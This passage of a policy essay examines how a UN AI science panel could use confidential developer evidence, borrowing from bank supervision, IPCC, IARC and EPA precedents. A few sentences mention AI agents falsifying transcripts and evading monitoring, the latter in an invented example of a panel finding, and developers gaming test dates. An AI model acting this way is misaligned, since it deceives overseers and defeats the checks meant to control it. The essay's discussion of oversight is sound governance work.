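According to Hsu, 25 G-SIBs and five banks of domestic importance from 11 jurisdictions were reporting by October 2023. Each bank sends its figures only to its home supervisor, which checks their quality and passes them to the Hub. The Hub then sends standard reports to the participating authorities. Foreign officials therefore receive a bank's confidential data only through a regulator the bank already deals with.

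Supervisors and central banks from the 11 jurisdictions signed a memorandum that governs the exchange. Before joining, they assessed one another's secrecy laws. Members may use the data only for specified purposes, such as supervising banks and watching for threats to the financial system. Anything beyond the standard reports requires written consent from the home authorities. A group of senior supervisors monitors compliance and decides on changes. Tracy notes that the reports do not mask the banks' names, so a supervisor in one country can see the position of a particular bank in another country.

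International bodies that don't supervise banks get much less data. According to the Bank for International Settlements, designated staff at selected institutions receive special reports "from time to time". These contain only combined figures, and every participating home authority has to approve their release. Nobody outside these authorities and institutions can obtain the data.

Like the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which receives these special reports, a science panel would need the information without having any power over the companies. The rule that every authority must approve a report could be a serious obstacle. If 11 authorities each approved a report 95% of the time, independently of one another, all of them would approve only 57% of reports. In practice authorities influence one another, and a member with doubts may ask for a change before refusing, but the rule still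 favours reports that offend nobody.

### From a bank's spreadsheet to a published report

The Hub informs officials, whereas the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision uses confidential data to inform the public. The Committee sets international standards for banks and monitors how they would affect those banks. Regulators from 25 of its 27 member countries and territories, including the United States and China, generally take part in the monitoring, according to its *Methodology of Basel III monitoring analyses* (2025). The exceptions are Russia, which the Bank for International Settlements has suspended from its activities, and Hong Kong, whose largest banks belong to groups that report elsewhere.

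The exercise works as follows:

1. The Committee publishes a workbook, instructions, answers to common questions and the specifications of its data quality checks.
2. Each bank fills in the workbook for its whole group, as of 30 June or 31 December.
3. The national supervisor collects the figures. It can compare them with the bank's regular returns before it passes them on.
4. The Committee's secretariat, with analysts from several national authorities, combines the figures.
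5. The Committee publishes averages and totals for large international banks, for the G-SIBs among them and for smaller banks, and some results by region. It does not give researchers anything more detailed.

The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026), published in March, covers 150 banks as of June 2025, including 101 large international banks, 29 of which are global systemically important banks. The report describes the banks' data submissions as "voluntary and confidential" but says some countries may make the data collection compulsory.

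Small groups need the most care, because a figure for a country with one large bank would reveal that bank's own figure. The Committee publishes regional results only for Europe, the Americas and the rest of the world. Even these groups can be small. One analysis included only 13 large banks from the Americas, compared with 28 from Europe and 44 from the rest of the world.

For its averages, the Committee treats all the banks in a group as if they were one. Let Cᵢ be bank i's capital and Wᵢ its assets, weighted by how risky they are. The average capital ratio is

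(C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ).

An average weighted by assets can hide a weak bank. If a large bank has capital of 140 against assets of 1,000 and a small one has 4 against 100, their capital ratios are 14% and 4%, but the weighted average is 144/1,100, or 13.1%.

The Committee therefore also publishes the total shortfall, which adds up how far each bank is below a target ratio r and ignores any bank above it:

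shortfall = the sum of max(0, r × Wᵢ − Cᵢ) over all banks.

With a target of 7%, the small bank needs 7 and has 4, so the total shortfall is 3. The large bank's surplus doesn't offset it. In June 2025 the large international banks had an average ratio of 13.4% under the final version of the rules, but a combined shortfall of €0.8 billion in a lower grade of capital. None of that shortfall came from global systemically important banks, so readers could tell that at least one other large bank was short, but not which one.

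An AI panel could copy this directly. In the earlier example of six developers, the average hid one model that scored 48% against a danger threshold of 20%. If the panel instead published the total excess over the threshold, the figure would be 28 percentage points, and a government could see that at least one model had exceeded it.

### Supervisory colleges

The Hub and the monitoring exercise compare many banks, while a supervisory college is a standing group of authorities from different countries that discusses a single bank. The bank's home supervisor normally chairs it, and the other members come from countries where the bank has important branches or subsidiaries. Very large banks often have a small core college for sensitive matters and a wider one for general information.

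Members usually sign a written agreement that sets out what they will share, how they will protect it and when they may pass it on. They can then compare what the bank has told each of them, agree who will examine which part of the business, and question its managers together. After the 2008 crisis, the G20 called for colleges for all major cross-border financial firms, and EU law now requires them for banks with operations in several member states. Staff of the European Banking Authority may attend the EU's colleges, even though national authorities or the European Central Bank usually supervise the bank. Their attendance is a useful precedent for letting a panel's representative sit in on such meetings.

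A supervisory college can't discover what a bank hides from all its members, as the case of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) shows. BCCI had a holding company in Luxembourg, moved much of its business through the Cayman Islands and ran its operations largely from London. Its supervisors formed a college in the late 1980s but did not shut the bank until July 1991, after auditors had reported large-scale fraud. No single authority had been responsible for the whole group. The Basel Committee responded in 1992 with a standard that one home authority should supervise each international banking group as a whole.

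For AI, the equivalent would be a college for each major developer. The safety institutes and regulators that deal with OpenAI, for instance, could compare what the company had told each of them. They would need the company's permission or legal authority to exchange anything they had received in confidence. BCCI's history suggests they should agree on which of them is responsible for understanding the company as a whole.

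### Where the system falls short

Coverage is incomplete. The 25 G-SIBs that Hsu cited were a little over 80% of the total, and Tissot and Bese Goksu explain that some of the missing banks are based outside the participating jurisdictions. Smaller banks have been dropping out of the Basel Committee's exercise. Banking Day's *'Most' banks pass Basel III monitoring* counted 125 of them at the end of 2013. The sample had 59 at the end of 2024, according to the Basel Committee (2025), and 49 six months later. The number of large international banks was almost the same in mid-2025 as in 2013. Voluntary reporting seems to last longest where supervisors care most about the answers, so an AI scheme that relies on goodwill may also lose participants.

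Agreements to share confidential data take a long time to reach. The Hub opened more than four years after Lehman's failure, even though the G20 had asked for the work and the supervisors already knew one another. Four years later, Tissot and Bese Goksu wrote that the members and the international bodies were still settling the practical details of what those bodies could receive. One difficulty was that national laws differed, so some of the figures were public in the United States but confidential elsewhere. Another was that the data could identify firms that did not report to the Hub and had never agreed to have their data shared.

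Publication is slow too. Results for June 2025 came out nine months later, in March 2026, and those for the end of 2025 were available by October 2026 (Mok, 2026, *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025*). A nine-month delay is tolerable for rules that take years to phase in, but too long for a warning about an AI model.

Published results can contain errors. The Basel Committee published its results for the end of 2024 on 23 October 2025, then republished them on 18 November after receiving corrected data from one jurisdiction. The correction changed the estimated effect of the new rules on large banks. An outsider could not have found the mistake without the confidential figures. The Committee disclosed what it had changed, and a panel should do the same.

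Banks can also make their figures look better than they usually are. Some shrink their business shortly before the reporting date for the assessment that decides which banks count as G-SIBs and must hold extra capital, then expand it again afterwards. In October the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against this "window dressing". An AI developer that knows the date of a test, or which version of its model the panel will ask about, could prepare in a similar way. A panel could choose the date or the version at random.

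In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had accessed its executives' and employees' emails, which included highly sensitive information on banks' financial condition. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly then limited what they sent the agency electronically. The OCC shares data with the Hub, though the breach was not at the Hub itself. The two banks held back data even though the OCC supervises them, and an AI developer would probably react the same way to a breach.

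It is hard to tell how much the shared data have helped. Hsu said that during the European debt crisis, which began to spread in 2011, only the pooled report showed authorities the financial system's overall exposure to troubled governments and banks. That is a concrete benefit, but he was speaking for a member agency at the Hub's anniversary. He also said that asking and answering questions together brings more benefit than the reports do. The IMF and FSB's *G20 Data Gaps Initiative (DGI-2)* (2022) credits the wider programme with helping policymakers understand risk better, though both bodies were judging their own work. The FSB was more cautious in 2011, writing that nobody could know whether better data would have changed decisions in the crisis.

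Good figures also don't guarantee that a bank is safe. Credit Suisse reported a capital ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022, well above its minimum, but needed a rescue the following March because its customers were withdrawing their money. A panel that collected only the results of standard AI tests could likewise see good scores and miss dangers that the tests don't measure.

### How far AI resembles banking

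In *The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board", modelled partly on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), to respond when AI threatens international stability. They focused mainly on managing such disruptions rather than on how the board would obtain companies' records, which is where AI governance and bank supervision differ most.

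| Feature | Banking | Advanced AI | Could a panel copy it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to report | A bank that wants to keep its licence has to answer its supervisor | The EU can demand documents, but access elsewhere is mostly voluntary | No |
| Standard definitions | Public forms and instructions, on top of long-established accounting rules | Developers define and run many of their own tests | Yes, for a first set of questions |
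| Number of firms | 30 in the Hub and 150 in the monitoring exercise | About half a dozen leading developers | No, so averages give much weaker protection |
| Supervisors with sanctions | They can fine a bank, restrict its business or close it | The EU can fine developers, while safety institutes test by agreement | No |
| Mutual dependence | Each participating country has banks that are exposed to the others' | A few countries host nearly all the leading developers | Only in part |
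| Military value | Mostly limited to economic pressure | High for some abilities, such as cyberattack | Only with less sensitive data |

The Basel Committee and the UN panel both lack formal power, which makes the legal differences between them easier to misjudge. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) states that the Committee has no supranational authority and that its decisions have no legal force. However, the Committee's members are central banks and regulators that can demand a bank's books in their own countries, while the UN panel's members have no such power anywhere. Even when a bank volunteers data for the monitoring exercise, it sends them to an authority with considerable power over it.

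Mutual dependence may be the hardest feature to reproduce. Supervisors in the Hub share information about their own banks and receive information about banks that could hurt them. Most UN members have no leading AI developer, so they have nothing comparable to offer. If an AI hub copied the banking rule and sent detailed reports only to the home authorities of the reporting companies, the United States and China would receive them and most countries would get nothing. The United States, which hosts most of the leading developers, would contribute the most and perhaps learn the least. It has some reason to take part, because a dangerous model released in another country could be used against Americans, but its government would have to believe that sharing data reduces that danger.

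A single veto could also restrict access more in an AI hub, because there are few home authorities. A refusal by the US government could leave the other members with very little information, whereas no single country supplies most of the banks in the Hub.

Bank data have military uses, since a government planning sanctions would want to know which banks depend on an enemy's money. A record of how an AI agent broke into a network is more directly dangerous than a list of loans, because an attacker could use it to repeat the break-in. Russia's suspension shows that war can end cooperation even over bank data, so anyone designing an AI arrangement would have to expect that it could happen there too. The arrangement could begin by sharing facts with little military value, such as how long outside testers had with each model.

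If bank supervisors name a weak bank, its customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure the supervisors feared. This reason for secrecy mostly doesn't apply to AI. Naming an AI model with weak safeguards may attract attackers, but it doesn't weaken the safeguards, and customers can switch to another model. A panel should therefore not adopt the supervisors' habit of never naming banks. Once a developer has had time to fix a problem, the case for naming the developer is much stronger than the case for naming a weak bank.

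### What a panel could borrow

A panel could publish a reporting form without anyone's permission. For each test, developers might have to report which version of the model they tested, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts it had, which tools it could use and how they graded the result. Developers could refuse to fill in the form, but those that did would give comparable answers. The public workbook in the Basel exercise also lets outsiders see exactly what the Committee asked, even though they can't see the replies.

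The panel could also start with one narrow question, as the supervisors did with their lists of 20 exposures. Tissot and Bese Goksu describe data sharing as a way of building trust, in which each step has to succeed before members agree to a larger one. A suitable first question might be how long outside experts needed to get past each model's safeguards, since safety institutes already have some of this data.

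Those institutes could take on part of the home authorities' role in banking. They could assess one another's secrecy rules, agree on permitted uses and pool results that developers had cleared for sharing. The panel would receive special reports with combined figures. An IMF presentation on the Hub suggested doing more of the analysis inside the hub, as a third remedy besides combining figures and removing names. On that model, the panel would send its questions to the institutes' analysts and receive conclusions instead of data. The panel should ask for approval by a large majority of the institutes rather than all of them, although each institute would still need a veto over the evidence it had contributed.

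Bank supervisors may also have evidence on AI. In May the Basel Committee (2026) discussed how advanced models could change the speed and scale of cyberattacks on banks, and agreed to keep exchanging what its members learn. Many supervisors can require banks to report serious cyber incidents. A panel could ask the Committee for a yearly count of attacks in which supervisors suspect AI played a part. The panel would then learn something about the harm AI does without needing documents from developers.

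An AI hub would also depend on regulators that mostly do not exist yet. They would need the power to require a complete report from every leading developer, check it against the company's own systems and punish false reporting. The EU's AI Office has some of these powers over companies that offer models in Europe. A developer's home government is better placed to use them, because the staff, records and internal models are usually in that country. Until the United States and China each have an authority that has these powers and is willing to share what it collects, a hub could pool only what developers had chosen to disclose.

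## Whether readers can trust conclusions they cannot check

Readers of the Basel Committee's reports can't recalculate its averages, but they know that the supervisors who supplied the figures can punish a bank that lies. A science panel that drew on a developer's confidential files couldn't offer that assurance. It would have to persuade readers that it had understood the evidence and seen enough of it, and many would have good reason to doubt both.

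### The objection

The Royal Society, founded in 1660, has the motto *Nullius in verba*, roughly "take nobody's word for it". People believe a scientific result because anyone with the skill and equipment can inspect the work and try to repeat it, including rivals who want it to fail. A panel that announces "we have seen the evidence" asks readers to trust its members' reputations instead of the data.

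Governments have been asked before to trust conclusions they could not check. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, described Iraq's weapons programmes to the UN Security Council and said that "every statement I make today is backed up by sources, solid sources". His account of mobile laboratories for biological weapons came largely from one informant, who later admitted making it up. Several governments doubted Powell but could not question the informant.

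Defenders of confidential access can reply that nearly all scientific belief involves trust. *Peer Review* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, calls peer review a "bedrock norm of science" despite its many flaws, and reviewers rarely rerun an experiment. The reply describes scientists' habits fairly, but it only partly answers the objection. People who trust a published paper rely on the possibility that a rival could examine it and expose its errors, whereas a rival can examine a confidential file only if the panel arranges it.

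### Three kinds of harm

Secrecy makes errors harder to find. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential paper linking high public debt to slow growth. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a graduate student trying to reproduce it for a class, got their spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five countries. If a panel chose who could check its work, it would probably not choose a graduate student like Herndon.

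Countries with no representative among those who read the confidential evidence may also doubt a correct conclusion. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that governments accept an institution as legitimate when it seems responsive to their priorities and represents different national contexts. During the negotiations over the UN panel, developing countries asked for light government guidance and more say in nominations, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. If the panel warned against a cheap model used in Kenyan clinics, based on logs that no African member had read, Kenya's health ministry might well ignore the warning.

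Finally, companies gain influence by choosing what to show. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a panel with all the evidence reaches the right verdict 90% of the time. But there is a 50% chance that the developer has shown only reassuring files, in which case the panel always says "safe". The chance that a "safe" verdict is right is then

(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) / [(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1)] = 0.95 / 1.5 ≈ 63%.

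A verdict of "dangerous" can come only from the full evidence, so it is still right 90% of the time. Readers can therefore trust a confidential finding more when it hurts the company than when it helps. It isn't always clear which effect a finding will have, because a report that a model is alarmingly capable may also attract investors. But a panel should demand much more before using private evidence to reassure the public than before using it to issue a warning.

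### How climate and cancer assessments treat unavailable sources

The IPCC accepts some sources without peer review, such as industry reports. For a source that is not publicly or commercially available, the IPCC (2018) has this procedure:

1. The authors check its quality and send a copy to the unit that supports their working group.
2. The report lists it among the references.
3. The working group's co-chairs give it to any reviewer who asks for it during the review.
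4. The secretariat keeps it after publication, in case someone reports an error.

Reviewers may not cite, quote or distribute unpublished material, according to an IPCC note for the review of its land report. The IPCC later publishes the reviewers' names and comments, with the authors' replies. It does not accept personal communications of scientific results as sources, so an engineer's informal remark to a panel member would not count.

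These rules work for documents that are hard to obtain, but not for secret ones. Hundreds of people review an IPCC report, and no developer would let that many read its test records. The useful principle is that critics can ask for a source, and the authors don't decide whether they get it. An AI panel could let any reviewer challenge a specific claim, have a vetted outside expert check it against the confidential records, and publish the challenge with the expert's answer.

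The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) is stricter. Its Monographs assess whether chemicals and other exposures can cause cancer, and they generally consider only studies that are published, accepted for publication or otherwise publicly available in final form (IARC 2019). For products such as pesticides and medicines, IARC invites companies, through their regulators, to make unpublished studies public by a deadline. The experts consider such a study only if enough information is public for an outsider to judge whether the company reported selectively, how good the study was, and what it found.

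A developer could meet much of IARC's standard without publishing anything hazardous. It could list every test it ran, so that readers could spot selective reporting, and publish its methods and scores while leaving out the dangerous questions and answers. Raw logs and training recipes would not meet the standard, so a panel that adopted it would lose most of what confidential access could offer.

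The American Chemistry Council, an industry lobby, complains that IARC refuses most unpublished studies and resists outside peer review of its own Monographs. The council's members could solve the first problem by publishing the studies, but the second complaint is reasonable.

Different rules about which evidence a panel may use can contribute to different conclusions. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. That November the European Food Safety Authority, which had also read unpublished company studies, concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer. The two bodies disagreed partly because they had asked somewhat different questions, and outsiders struggled to tell how much the unpublished studies mattered. In 2019 an EU court ruled that the authority had been wrong to withhold the studies.

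### When a demand for openness excludes sound research

In April 2018 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to make public the data and models behind the main studies that support its major regulations. In the National Academies' *Academies Presidents Comment on the EPA's Proposed Rule for Strengthening Transparency* (2018), the presidents of the three American academies of science, engineering and medicine wrote that the proposal was broadly in line with their own advice, but that overly strict requirements could make EPA discard valid evidence. Thorp, Skipper and colleagues, who edited six leading journals, made a similar argument in *Joint statement on EPA proposed rule and public availability of data* (2019). They pointed out that researchers can't freely share the genomes of thousands of patients, since even anonymous records can sometimes be traced to a person.

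Critics worried most about two studies of air pollution, the Harvard Six Cities Study and one by the American Cancer Society. Researchers had followed tens of thousands of people for nearly two decades and promised to keep their medical details and addresses confidential. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *The Downfall of the “Secret Science” Rule*, the two studies are the foundation of American limits on fine particles.

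EPA softened the rule before issuing the final version on 6 January 2021. That version covered only data on how harm increases with exposure. The American Institute of Physics reported that EPA dropped an outright prohibition and would instead have given less weight to major studies whose data were not available. A study could still keep its full weight if EPA provided restricted access to its data that was good enough for independent validation, and the agency's head could exempt individual studies.

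The rule lasted 26 days before a federal court in Montana annulled it on 1 February. EPA had issued it under a power to manage its own internal affairs, and the court held that a rule on how to weigh evidence went beyond that power, as EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021) explains. The court did not decide whether studies with private data deserve less weight.

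The idea has since returned in a milder form. The White House's May 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, requires federal agencies to publish the data behind influential science where practicable, with exceptions for personal and confidential business information. It also makes transparency one of several factors in judging a study, alongside its design and whether others can replicate it. This is much easier to defend than automatically discounting studies that lack transparency. EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) lists no new version of the 2021 rule among the agency's activities up to January 2026, though EPA has proposed to adopt the order's definition for its chemical risk evaluations.

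The scientists' arguments against EPA's rule only partly support confidential access to AI companies. The dispute shows that a panel would be wrong to reject evidence merely because it is private. But secrecy in the air pollution studies protected patients who had no stake in the result, and the researchers who held the data were not the polluters, whereas secrecy in AI would protect the company under assessment. A panel should therefore be more suspicious of a developer's private evidence than of a hospital's.

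### The criticism of July 2026

The UN panel's preliminary report warned about developers' self-assessment, but its claims about what AI can do rested heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, including benchmark scores and an estimate of how fast the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. A week after the report was published, Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel for this, arguing that it can't rely on such evidence without stating how it corrects for the problem it warned about.

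Leaving that evidence out would have produced a worse report, but the panel could have told readers which claims depended on it.

Confidential access would answer the criticism only if panel members, rather than developers, selected the evidence. If panel members drew their own sample of a developer's test records, they could find out whether the published scores were typical or the best of fifty attempts. If the developer just sent a few extra results marked "confidential", the problem would get worse, because outsiders couldn't examine them. Outsiders can at least criticize a published benchmark for having bad questions, and can often rerun it on the public model.

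Tucker and colleagues also want the panel to publish the evidence submitted to it and records of its deliberations. The panel couldn't publish confidential files, but it could publish a list of them, with the source and general subject of each. Such a list is needed more for the panel's thematic briefs, which the Council on Foreign Relations says get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. The panel would also be most tempted to use private logs in a brief on a recent incident.

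### Repeating the analysis with a second team

The air pollution studies are a precedent for checking secret data. In the late 1990s Harvard and the American Cancer Society let a separate team, led by the Canadian statistician Daniel Krewski, reanalyse their data in confidence. The Health Effects Institute, which EPA and the motor industry fund jointly, organised the work. Krewski's team checked the records, got nearly the same results as the original researchers, and then analysed the data in many other ways. They still found a link between pollution and deaths, though it was weaker among better-educated people.

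Joint funding helped because the carmakers had a strong reason to want a mistake found. An AI panel should similarly choose a second team that includes doubters and people from countries with no member in the reading group. The team should write its own analysis before it sees the panel's.

A second team mostly catches mistakes in analysis. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer's files are misleadingly incomplete, and a 10% chance that a team misreads files that are complete. One team is then right 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. If a second team catches four fifths of the first team's misreadings, this rises to 0.8 × 0.98, or about 78%. Adding more teams cannot raise it above 80% if they all read the same files. The second team should therefore make its own request to the developer and draw its own sample.

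The reanalysis also did not settle the political argument. In 2013, 13 years after Krewski's team reported, a committee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed EPA for the data, and the 2021 rule followed. A second team may convince scientists, and perhaps governments that helped choose it, but it probably won't convince people whose real complaint is about the policy.

### Methods registered in advance and published dissent

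If a panel sets its question, measures and danger threshold before it opens the files, it can't later pick whichever measure gives the most striking result. Some evidence that this matters comes from a 2015 study by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin of large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when registering a trial's measures in advance became standard, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published afterwards. Other research practices changed too, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

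If an AI panel published its plan in advance, the developer would know what to tidy up. The panel could instead deposit the plan with a neutral officer, publish only its digital fingerprint, and release the text with the report. Anyone could then confirm that the plan had not changed. The panel will also find things it did not plan to look for, as METR and Redwood did when they discovered that agents had falsified transcripts. It should report such findings but mark them as unplanned. These steps do not help if the files are incomplete.

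Readers can learn from published dissent how contested a conclusion is. The IPCC requires its authors to record scientifically valid views that they can't reconcile with the consensus. IARC counts broad agreement as consensus even without unanimity, and the chair may poll the members. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel's preliminary report presented a broad consensus, with only a note that "no member endorses every point".

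If one of five readers of confidential evidence dissents but can't publicly explain why, it is hard to tell whether she found a fatal flaw or has a grudge. She should at least be allowed to say whether she disputes the data, the method or the interpretation, and to give the second team her full reasons. Unanimity isn't very reassuring either if the developer influenced the choice of readers.

### Labels for types of evidence

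A panel could mark each important claim with a label that shows who is able to check it.

| Label | What supports the claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Public data, or tests on a model anyone can use | Anyone with the skill |
| Published by the owner | A developer's public report, without the underlying records | Only people the developer admits |
| Private, checked twice | Confidential records that two separate teams examined | Vetted experts |
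| Private, checked once | Confidential records that one team examined | Nobody outside that team so far |
| Company statement | The developer's word, in public or in private | Nobody so far |

When a claim has several sources, its label should match the most open evidence that is enough to support the claim by itself. If public tests already show that agents can break into a well-defended network, the claim is "open", even if the panel has also read private logs that support it. The claim is "private" if the panel could not support it without the logs.

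The label should be separate from the panel's confidence rating, because a random sample of 600 private logs may be far better evidence than ten public anecdotes. If governments ignored everything marked "private", they would be applying the EPA's abandoned rule without its exceptions. The panel could reduce this risk by printing the rating and the label together, for example "high confidence; private, checked twice".

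Labeling the conclusions that rest on confidential evidence helps most with the influence of companies, because readers can see how many conclusions depend on what companies provided. The labels don't reveal errors. They may make excluded countries more suspicious at first, though a ministry is likely to react better if it learns from the report, rather than from a newspaper, that half the conclusions rest on confidential evidence.

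### Releasing the evidence later

A fixed date for releasing the files gives outsiders a chance to find errors eventually. It may also make the panel more careful now, since its members know that outside researchers will read the files. Countries without a reader would get the same evidence as everyone else, but later.

The delay before the records become public is a serious weakness. If a government bans a product in 2027 based on the panel's findings, and outsiders discover in 2030 that the panel misread the logs, the company may already have gone out of business. If the panel wrongly called a model safe, the harm may already have happened. A developer that knows its records will become public may also share fewer of them.

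The panel would also need a broader rule on corrections than the IPCC's, which covers only errors that authors could have avoided with the information available at the time. Suppose the released files show that the panel's conclusion was wrong because a developer withheld evidence of 20 serious incidents. The panel could not have avoided the error, but it should still correct the conclusion and state that the developer withheld the evidence.

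### One claim, rewritten

An invented panel report contains this sentence: "The panel has examined confidential records and concludes that AI agents at a leading developer often evade monitoring." Readers can't tell how many records the panel saw, who chose them or what "often" means. A better version would be longer:

> Published tests show that AI agents can evade monitoring (high confidence; open). At one developer, they did so in about 3% of the logs we examined (medium confidence; private, checked twice). Three of our 40 members drew 600 logs at random from about 60,000 and found 18 cases. The developer withheld all logs from one unreleased model, citing security. Two experts from a safety institute agreed with us on 15 of the 18 cases and found no others in 100 further logs from our sample. One of the three members thinks most of the cases were software faults. No public evidence shows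 how often this happens at the company. The logs will become public in 2029, with the methods the agents used removed.

With these details, a statistician who has never seen the logs can still criticise the work. She can calculate from the sample size that the true rate is probably between 2% and 5%, if the readers classified every log correctly. She can also point out that finding no missed cases in 100 logs is weak reassurance, because up to about 3% of the 582 logs that the panel had cleared could still contain evasion. That would add about 17 cases and nearly double the rate. She could publicly ask the second team to read more of the cleared logs.

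Even a government that trusts none of the confidential findings could require developers to test whether their monitoring works, because the published tests alone support that requirement. It would need to trust the 3% figure to decide how urgent the problem is. Either way, it would have no basis for treating this developer as worse than its competitors, because the panel read only this developer's logs.
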